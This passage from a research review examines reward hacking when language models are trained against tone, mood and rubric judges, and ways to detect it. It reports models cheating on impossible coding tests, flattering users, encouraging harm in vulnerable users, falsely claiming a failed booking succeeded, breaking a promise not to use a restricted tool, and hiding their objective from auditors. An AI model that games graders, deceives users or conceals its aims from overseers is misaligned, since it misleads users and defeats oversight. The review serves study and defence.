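| Direct, 14 billion, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, with the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, with the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

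How often a judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test predicted little about the policy it would produce. The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge equally often but produced very different policies, and the direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement.

The apparent success was another exploit. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter policy and found that it consistently earned its high scores by misleading the judge instead of doing what users had asked. Warning the gold judge about the exploit in its instructions did not help. The same policy also did well on a newer version of Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4.1, scoring 89.6 percent in creative writing, compared with 85.2 percent for Gemini 2.5.

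A related policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2 percent on the test's hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's much stronger o3 at 86.8. Both scores were already corrected for style, but this correction removes the average effect of features like length and formatting, so an exploit that works through something else can still raise the score.

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite, that direct judges did better. In both studies, the better kind of judge worked the same way as the gold judge, so policies trained with it may simply learn to produce what the gold judge scores highly, even where those scores are mistaken.

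In Liu's experiment, a small policy learned to mislead two stronger judges, although its training reward came only from a third, smaller judge. The exploit did not involve changing the tone or rewording the same answer, but the result bears on laundering because developers might hope that a stronger judge would not be misled by better wording.

### Calm words and internal states

Training with a reward that penalizes angry or distressed language might change whatever inside the model produces such language, or it might change only the words.

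*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average for all emotions to get an "emotion vector", a direction in the activations for that emotion. Researchers can test whether a vector affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model writes, a method called steering. The paper doesn't claim that the model feels anything.

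In one experiment, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. As the researchers moved from suppressing the "desperate" vector to strengthening it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. Strengthening the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65 to about 10 percent.

The change was not always visible in the text. On one task, strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the model's cheating rate from 30 percent to 100 percent, yet the printed transcript shows no emotion. When the researchers suppressed the "calm" vector instead, the model cheated just as often but wrote outbursts in capital letters. A judge of tone could object only to the second transcript.

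Sofroniew and colleagues argue that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them, and that this concealment could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. These are inferences, because they did not train a model with a reward for composure. They inserted the desperation from outside, so their experiment shows that composed text can occur alongside a strong "desperate" vector, but not that such a reward would produce the combination.

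*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) came closer to testing the argument. Google's Gemma models often wrote despairing messages when users repeatedly rejected their answers. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained Gemma with DPO on 280 pairs, each made up of a preferred calm response and a rejected frustrated response to the same puzzle. The share of responses rated 5 or higher fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, and scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

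A measure of emotion in the model's middle layers also fell significantly, even when the trained model processed text that already expressed strong frustration. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all layers, while training only layers 40 onwards did not work well. If the model had merely learned to replace words late in its computation, one would expect training the later layers to be enough.

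So in this case the training did more than hide the emotion, although the evidence comes from one model and an indirect measure. The fix was incomplete, since 38 percent of the trained model's continuations still scored 5 or higher when the researchers made it continue a response that was already extremely frustrated. Soligo and colleagues warn that a more capable model might be better at controlling its words while keeping the internal state.

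### When better wording is a real improvement

Sometimes the developer wants to fix the wording itself. If a chatbot sneers when it refuses a request, it should still refuse, but courteously. OpenAI's rules against judgmental refusals had this purpose. Gemma's calmer replies are better for the user even if it doesn't solve more puzzles than before. The calm summary of the strike is also better than the hostile one in one respect, because it doesn't unfairly call the drivers greedy.

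The preferred tone depends on the request, and a civil answer has the wrong tone when the user asks for abuse. In the Chatbot Arena data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects users who asked for abuse with prompts such as "Roast me".

Rewording counts as laundering only if the fault is in the content, the content stays the same, and the developer treats the higher score as a sign that the text is fairer or more accurate. For the strike summary, the same content means the same facts included, the same facts left out and the same false claim. If the score is meant to measure civility and nobody reads more into it, the calm rewrite deserves its higher score.

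A few words can change the content, so the condition is harder to check than it sounds. "The company cancelled 300 journeys" and "the drivers' strike cancelled 300 journeys" are equally calm but assign responsibility differently. Tone and content can also change together inside a model. When a user claimed to paint future events, Claude Sonnet 4.5 politely doubted it. After Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the model's "loving" vector, it called the supposed ability "a profound gift". Making a model warmer can therefore change what its answer asserts, which is a different failure from laundering.

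Comparing the rate of bad content on the same prompts before and after training shows whether a whole policy has improved in more than tone. Suppose that before training, 30 summaries in 100 are hostile and 40 leave out one side's case, and after training only 2 are hostile. If 40 still leave out one side's case, the reward has made the summaries more polite but no less slanted. If only 15 do, the policy has also become fairer, and most of the summaries that changed are not cases of laundering.

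## Rewards based on how the user feels

A reply can sound warm without making a lonely person feel less lonely. A developer who wants a comforting chatbot may therefore prefer to score the user's mood rather than the reply's tone. But agreeing with people usually cheers them up faster than correcting them, so this reward can teach a chatbot to confirm false beliefs.

### Training against a simulated mood

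RLVER's reward is a simulated user's final emotion score divided by 100. Wang and colleagues at Tencent had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, play the user, and gave each simulated user one of eight hidden intentions. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, users believe they did nothing wrong and want the policy to agree, and in 57 they want praise for something they did. In half the scenarios, they want something more demanding, such as advice, self-reflection or an analysis of what went wrong.

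After each reply, the simulator infers what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the hidden intention, and how the user would feel about it. It then raises or lowers the emotion score by up to 10 points and writes the user's next message in a matching mood. The conversation ends when the score reaches 0 or 100, or when the turns run out.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It was told to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. The best version was trained with PPO and wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

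| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support (average final mood) | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Everyday chat (average final mood) | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

Training brought this small model level with GPT-4o, which scored 79.9, on emotional support, with little loss on other tasks. However, DeepSeek-V3 supplied both the training reward and the test scores, and the simulated user reacted to the new test scenarios in the same way as it had in training. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) provides some support from a different benchmark, where RLVER and two other methods that learn from the user's state improved that state more than two methods that imitate supportive replies did.

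### Does a simulated user prevent reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores "verifiable" and argue that the design avoids the reward hacking seen with learned reward models. Each score comes with written reasons that a researcher can read, and the variety of users makes it harder for one trick to please them all. These are real advantages, but the scores can't be verified in the way a maths answer can, because the simulator is a prompted judge of feelings and has no correct mood to check its score against.

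The researchers show that higher scores did not simply come from longer replies, and they offer this as evidence against reward hacking. It rules out padding but not flattery, because a policy can flatter someone in a few words.

However, praise and deep empathy became much more common in the policy's replies during training, while advice and problem analysis stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as progress from shallow solutions to real empathy, but half of the simulated users wanted advice, analysis or help with self-reflection. They acknowledge in the appendix that the standard simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply misses the user's goal. Still, the little advice that the best model gave went from lowering users' moods to raising them, so its timing or quality had probably improved.

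A stricter simulator, which responded well only when a reply addressed the hidden goal, did not solve the problem. It reacted positively to 33 percent of a fixed set of replies, compared with 52 percent for the standard version. Policies trained with it did worse even when tested on the strict simulator, where the best scored 44.7, against 59.6 for standard training. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak policy too little feedback to learn from. Strictness also doesn't make the simulator reward truth, since a strict user whose goal is to hear agreement will still respond well to it.

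### A reward for sounding human

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a companion chatbot with rewards from two judges instead of a simulated user's reported mood. One judge infers from the conversation what the user needs and gives 1 point if the reply meets that need better than a reference reply. The other gives 1 point if it classifies the reply as written by a person. The trained model beat the original model in 79.9 percent of comparisons made by a language model.

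The researchers report several cases of reward hacking along the way. They first used prompted commercial models to judge whether text sounded human. The reward kept rising while the policy's output became stranger. In one printed example, the text tells a socially anxious friend that secular morality is only a shackle, adds "you are the light in my eyes", and ends with "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled it human with 95 percent confidence and interpreted the repetition as overflowing emotion. On a collection of such outputs, Gemini was right 12.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 28.1 percent.

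Zhang and colleagues then trained their own judges. One read only the reply and recognized 90.6 percent of the difficult examples, but a policy trained with it learned to sound natural while ignoring logic. Another, which also read the conversation, recognized only 31.3 percent of them, but it was the one that worked as a training reward. For empathy, the researchers also tried an ordinary reward model. It was 98 percent accurate on their test set, but it favoured longer replies, and within a few steps the policy was writing replies of the maximum allowed length. A judge that reasoned before comparing replies gave steadier training.

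These results weaken the argument that a prompted model resists hacking because it hasn't been trained on preferences. They don't show that RLVER's simulator failed in the same way, because the simulator answers a different question. But Zhang and colleagues criticize the framework behind that simulator for letting one agent both hold the conversation and score it. In their own evaluation, the agent that plays the user doesn't know the scoring criteria.

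### An unanswered invitation

A false belief can raise the reward. Suppose Nina emailed her sister an invitation to a birthday dinner and has heard nothing for six days. She tells the chatbot that her sister is cutting her off, but also mentions that she sent the invitation to her sister's office email and that her sister changed jobs last month.

An agreeable policy replies that the silence is cruel and that Nina deserves better. When she asks whether she is right to be angry, it tells her she has good instincts about people. She says she may tell her sister not to bother coming, and it praises her for setting a boundary.

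A more careful policy tells Nina that the silence must hurt, then asks whether her sister can still read email at the old office. Nina feels foolish. The policy suggests a phone call, which she doesn't want to make, and helps her plan what to say. It turns out that her sister never saw the invitation.

| Policy | Start | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
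| Agreeable | 40 | 48 | 57 | 64 | 25 |
| Careful | 40 | 34 | 37 | 46 | 80 |

The reward is 0.64 for the agreeable policy and 0.46 for the careful one. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the best policy would raise the odds of the agreeable conversation over the careful one by a factor of $e^{0.18/0.05}$, or about 37. The user's mood the next day doesn't affect the reward, which is computed before then.

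RLVER bases its emotion score on questions about whether a reply suits the user's purpose, and none of them is about whether the reply is true. Correcting the user can still earn reward when the user wants critical analysis, or when enough turns remain for the user's mood to recover. It earns the least with users who want to hear that they were right.

The policy can support a user's belief without saying "you're right". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes open agreement from a deeper form in which a model builds arguments around the user's belief and leaves out the evidence against it. In Nina's case, leaving out the office address would be enough.

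A chatbot can accept a feeling without accepting the belief behind it. *Position* (2026) argues that labels that reward affirmation teach models to confuse the two. It cites reports of conversations in which people expressed fear about what they were experiencing, and the chatbot kept affirming their delusional interpretation instead of offering ordinary explanations. The reports don't establish that a particular reward caused this.

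### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in a deployed product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account in May said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had probably combined to cause it. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

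Before the release, a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI measured their reaction partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial was unlikely to reveal a fault in those ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

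This is strong evidence that user approval can mislead a developer. The evidence about how much the new reward contributed is weaker, because OpenAI called its account an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

### Warmth and wrong answers

A mood reward may also reduce accuracy indirectly, by making a model warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of warmth without using a reward. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy, then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

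The original models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 35 percent of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
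|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Three of the models were also fine-tuned on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the damage. Length doesn't explain it either. Warm replies were shorter, but the gap was still 7.0 points after correcting for this. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

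Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversations, so a model that learns one may lose some of the other. They tested imitation, not reinforcement learning, and don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. A reward based on users' moods could harm honesty less if the users valued accuracy, or more if they rewarded agreement.

The study also shows why RLVER's steady maths scores are weak evidence that its model stayed accurate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one decline in the smallest model. The errors appeared in open-ended answers, especially when the user was sad or mistaken. RLVER's benchmarks don't test how the trained model answers a sad user who is wrong about a fact.

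### Learning which users to mislead

The risk was known before the rollback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in therapy-style conversations with users who wanted encouragement. In another setting, a booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to talk the user out of the trip or to say that the booking had succeeded, since a user who believed this was as satisfied at the end of the conversation as one with a real booking.

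Williams and colleagues had designed the users to reward such behaviour, so the link between high ratings and bad advice is unsurprising. In a more informative second experiment, only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Giving everyone such encouragement would have lowered the model's ratings from the other 98 percent. The model learned to use the hints and behaved harmfully with the vulnerable users but normally with the rest, which would barely affect an average over all conversations.

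The trained models often scored little worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training improved the safety scores but did little to change the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. It is unknown how many real users would reward harm in this way, but the experiment shows that a small share may be enough to produce the harmful behaviour if a model can recognize them.

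### When comfort is the goal

Developers of emotional-support systems can reasonably answer much of this criticism, because improving the user's mood is part of what their systems are for. Someone who describes a bereavement usually wants to feel less alone, so a reply that lists the stages of probate fails even if it is accurate. Many replies in these conversations, such as an offer to listen, also make no factual claim that could be wrong.

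Some users defend behaviour that others call sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 10 percent were positive about such behaviour. One person who reported supporting people with severe depression described ChatGPT's affirmation as "validation and healing". Another user had become convinced that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept saying so. People who write about a chatbot online are not a representative sample, but a reward based on how users feel could plausibly lead to both experiences.

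Recent work tries to reward other effects on the user as well as mood. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, from November 2026, scores emotional relief and what it calls cognitive growth separately. It finds that training on both works better than training on a single measure of the user's state. In Nina's case, the agreeable policy would score well on relief but should score badly on growth, because she understands her situation no better.

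*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead changes the criteria from turn to turn, so that comfort can come first and a difficult question later. Adding these changing rubrics to RLVER improved results on three benchmarks, according to three different language-model judges. The paper warns that such a reward can make a policy more persuasive as well as more supportive, and asks developers to watch for manipulation and over-reliance.

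### Separating help from flattery

One remedy is to wait before scoring. Suppose the reward gives weight $w$ to Nina's mood the next day and the rest to her mood at the end of the conversation. The careful policy then earns more when

$$0.46(1-w) + 0.80\,w > 0.64(1-w) + 0.25\,w$$

which is true once $w$ exceeds about 0.25. *EmoLLM* (2026) describes an existing method, RLFF-ESC, that rewards replies according to simulated future interactions. The simulator must know more than the user does, though. If it shares Nina's belief that her sister is avoiding her, it will simulate a next day on which the angry message was justified, and the agreeable policy will win again.

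After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give more weight to real users' long-term satisfaction. Feedback from real users avoids the errors of a simulator, but it is slow and comes mostly from people who keep using the product. Some of them may come back because they have grown dependent on it.

Another remedy is to check separately what the reply asserts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. It is not yet known whether either would preserve both qualities. For medical or factual claims, a developer could withhold the mood reward whenever a reply endorses something false. Nobody in Nina's conversation knows whether the email arrived, so the check there would have to reject replies that go beyond the evidence, such as "she is being cruel," while allowing replies like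 "that must hurt."

Penalizing emotional similarity is a poorer substitute. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes the reward

$$R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{helpful}}(x,y) - \lambda_S \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(E(x),E(y)) - \tau\big)$$

where $E$ is a sentiment model that turns the user's message $x$ and the reply $y$ into lists of numbers, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike they are. The suggested values, $\lambda_S = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, are a theoretical starting point. With them, even a perfect echo of the user's emotion costs only 0.07 points, less than the 0.18 by which Nina's agreeable policy wins. A larger penalty would still target the wrong thing. A calm "Yes, your sister is cutting you off" could escape it, while a sad and sympathetic reply that mentioned the old office address might not.

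## Detecting exploitation during and after training

A developer who trains a policy against a judge of tone usually watches the judge's average score, which combines the credit that answers deserve with the credit the judge gives by mistake. If the average climbs from 0.5 to 0.7, deserved credit may have risen by 0.2, or fallen by 0.1 while mistaken credit grew by 0.3. The average looks the same in both cases, so the developer needs a second source of information.

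### Stronger judges

One such source is a better judge that has no influence on training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with a single judge supplying the reward by marking answers against a rubric for each question. At regular checkpoints, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the policy's answers under the same rubrics. They trained on each subject twice, once with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

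Their exploitation rate covers only what the policy has recently learned. To calculate it, they take the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit 25 training steps earlier, and find the share, weighted by points, that all three panel members reject.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
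| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak judge's medical run, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was false. The false share rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, independently supported this finding. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

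The rate can also rise because real progress slows. Suppose 61 of 100 new credits are deserved and 39 are false. If a later checkpoint has 21 deserved credits and still 39 false ones, the rate rises from 39 to 65 percent without any increase in false credit. Developers should therefore track the number of false credits too. Mahmoud and colleagues report that training did increase this number in these runs.

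The panel is not always right either. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with human experts' verdicts, its members and gpt-oss-120b all scored between 79 and 81. Some of the 15 to 28 percent may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at about 75.

The training judge's false credits were split about equally among answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that merely implied the required point, and answers that made a related point instead. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. A judge using a tone rubric can easily make them too. For example, if a criterion requires a reply to acknowledge the user's distress and suggest a next step, the judge may give full credit for sympathy alone.

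A panel that applies the same rubric can't reveal a fault in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel's models compare the trained and untrained policies twice, with the rubric and without it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when they didn't use it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

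About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent for avoiding a fault. The largest gain was on criteria that rewarded safety disclaimers. The policy met 25.6 percent of these before training and 60.4 percent afterwards. This resembles hedging inflation, although the rubrics rewarded these disclaimers and the figures don't show how many were unnecessary.

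The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. The judges without the rubric were told to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. The overall rating they gave fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. Still, all three judges rated the trained policy worse overall on the original questions.

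### The policy's own probabilities

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The gap is the average log probability per token that the policy gives these answers without the rubric, minus the average with it.

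For example, if the average is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as training teaches the policy to write the same answers without seeing the rubric as it would if it saw it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

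The measure works only if the policy writes good answers when its instructions include the rubric. Here it did, even before training. The panel scored the untrained model's medical answers about 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it.

This is a serious limit for tone rewards, because a policy given a rubric for supportiveness may write the bland answer about the meal boxes, and the gap would then close as blandness spread. Something similar happened in the medical run with the strong judge, where the gap kept closing to the end even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap can help a developer notice that training has stopped teaching the rubric, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong thing.

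### Training logs

A developer may have only the training log, with its prompts, answers and scores. Wang and colleagues used the planted biases in CHERRL to test whether a language-model agent could work out from such a log when exploitation began. The agent also saw the rubrics, but not the separate clean and biased scores. It could read answers from any step, run its own calculations and keep notes on its hypotheses. It typically compared early and late answers, identified a suspicious habit, measured how common the habit was at several steps, then looked more closely at the steps around which it became more common.

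The researchers compared two versions of this agent with four general coding agents and two fixed monitors. The monitors read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and couldn't choose which steps to check. The table gives the total error over six runs in locating the onset, and the results for the run with a planted bias towards blessing phrases.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Estimated onset in the tone run (reference: step 68) |
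|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, two versions | 120 and 167 | 75 and 83 |
| General coding agents | 198 to 420 | 68 to 101 |
| Fixed monitors | Missed three of six runs | No alert |

The fixed monitors missed the tone bias, probably because a polite closing looks normal in a single medical answer. Showing one of the monitors the training scores didn't help. The specialised workflow reduced the total error to 120 steps, from 198 when the same underlying model ran as a general coding agent.

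The specialised agents were better at identifying when the tone exploit began than at describing it. One called it "meta-commentary padding" and the other "verbosity inflation". Two of the general coding agents came closer, with "conversational-close injection" and "warm-closing emoji boilerplate". A developer who trusted the specialised agents' labels might have penalized length and left the friendly closings alone. The test also doesn't show how often the agents raise false alarms, because all six runs contained an exploit. But the better version costs only about five cents per run, so a developer can afford to have a person check the alerts.

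*Hodoscope* (2026) describes another way to search for faults without specifying them in advance. The method summarises a model's actions, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights regions where one group of outputs is unusually dense. People then decide whether the difference is a fault. The summaries leave out task-specific details, so a version for tone would probably have to compare the wording of the answers.

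### A list of correct answers

Where correct answers exist, a simple check can reveal an exploit that the judge misses. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a sweep of 16 training runs, one of which behaved strangely. A small model, Qwen3-4B, was learning to answer factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on a separate set of questions began to jump from about 5 percent to about 95 percent.

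Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. In a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3 percent of the answers, but only 6.7 percent passed this check. (The post doesn't explain why the judge's acceptance rate is so far below the 95 percent on the training curve.) The untrained model's answers had passed 8.0 percent of the time, so the policy had apparently learned no new facts, although it had learned to add headings, bullet points and sections titled "Key context".

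Running the judge again didn't expose the problem, because repeated runs reveal random error but not a consistent bias. In five runs on the same answers, the judge accepted between 32 and 34 percent each time.

Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to answers while keeping their content. Acceptance rose by 7 to 13 points for the models that hadn't learned the exploit. For the exploiting model, it rose by 10 points on one set of questions and fell by 4 on the other. With a different rewriter, the exploiting model's acceptance fell slightly on both sets, while the other models gained 12 to 17 points. This suggests that the exploiting model had already gained most of the credit available for layout during training. Matching the rewritten answers against the references would have shown whether the rewriter had corrected any answers.

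Tone has no list of correct answers, but a reply often should include particular facts, and a program can check for those. For example, it can check whether a reply about the meal boxes mentions the $20 loss, however kindly the reply is worded.

### Access to the trained model

When an auditor asks a model why it flatters people, its answer may be worthless. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*) built a model to test such audits. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations, and then used DPO to make it exploit most of them. The model also exploited five biases they had left out of the DPO stage. Finally, they trained it to conceal what it was doing.

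Before that last stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, the interrogator almost never could, even when it knew the biases. Two indirect methods also failed: having the model write the user's side of a conversation, and having it continue a third-person text about the assistant.

The researchers then examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them into simpler features. One feature was active on the words where the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or urging people to vote. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers already knew which biases to look for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

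Although the model hid its objective, its habits were still visible. In one printed conversation, it recommended documentaries after explaining photosynthesis. Counting such recommendations across many unrelated questions should expose the habit without requiring the model to confess.

A different audit asks whose preferences a model follows when they conflict. Ordinary outputs can't settle this, because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that serves the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore created a conflict. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred a behaviour $f$ and that the user or developer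 preferred its opposite. For the other, they claimed the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

where each rate is how often that copy shows the behaviour. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied the test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the work without it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing the task, and 24 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

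In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) checked the method by training one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The grader gap on a choice of coding style was 86 points in a model that others had trained to exploit rewards, compared with 33 in the original model.

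Models can game this test too. Højmark and colleagues print a case in which GPT-5.5 recognized the conflict as a test and followed the user's preference. A small gap also doesn't rule out exploitation, because a policy can pick up a rewarded habit without representing the grader. ChatGPT may have mentioned goblins simply because training had made the word more likely. A test for tone could use documents describing graders that reward reassurance and users who want frank criticism, but none appears to have been published.

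### A test plan for tone rewards

No single test detects every exploit, so a developer needs several, along with a comparison policy trained the same way but without the tone reward. Each test should run on the same prompts throughout training. In most of CHERRL's runs, the exploit's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of its onset. Running the tests every 25 steps would show such a rise as it happens, which running them every 500 steps might not.

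| Test | Exploits it should catch | Tested on tone? |
|---|---|---|
| Word and hedge counts | Stock phrases, hedging inflation | Word counts, yes; hedge counts under a tone reward, no |
| Variety of tone across prompts | Uniform neutrality, constant cheer | Partly, after ordinary post-training |
| Calibration | Hedging inflation, false confidence | No, only on stated confidence |
| Preservation of content | Stylistic laundering, vagueness, validation of the user | Partly, on models trained to sound warm |
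| Judge from another family | Mistakes specific to the training judge | Its weakness is known: judges share biases about tone |
| Human reading | Faults that nobody thought to measure | Yes, in the GPT-4o update |

**Word and hedge counts.** A program can count every word and short phrase and list those whose frequency has grown most compared with the other policy, so nobody has to guess the word in advance. OpenAI reports that the goblins, unlike many faults, did not show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. Samples must be large enough to catch rare phrases. If a phrase appears in one answer in 1,000, a set of 300 answers will contain no examples of it about 74 percent of the time. If it appears in 5 percent of answers, the same set should contain about 15 examples.

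*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides a list of hedges, including "might", "may", "perhaps" and "probably", and a rule for ignoring a match if a word such as "not" comes just before it. In the three answers about the bridge, the list matches two hedges in the justified answer, one in the automatic caveat and none in the vague answer. The count can therefore show that hedging has changed, but not whether it has become worse. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty from performed hesitancy, and finds performed hesitancy about twice as dense in language-model text as in human text.

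**Variety of tone.** The slope between wanted and received warmth applies here, but it still needs to be tested on a real policy. Detecting repeated wording requires a judge that sees many answers together. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, gave GPT-4o batches of answers and had it score them for repeated openings, closings and structure. Nearly all the answers from their smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately". Many of those answers were truthful, so a judge reading them one at a time might not have flagged them. Their reward concerned deception, but the same check could find a stock expression of sympathy.

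**Calibration.** If hedge counts rise, the developer should check whether the accuracy gap between unhedged and hedged answers is shrinking, and whether the model is giving checkable answers to fewer questions.

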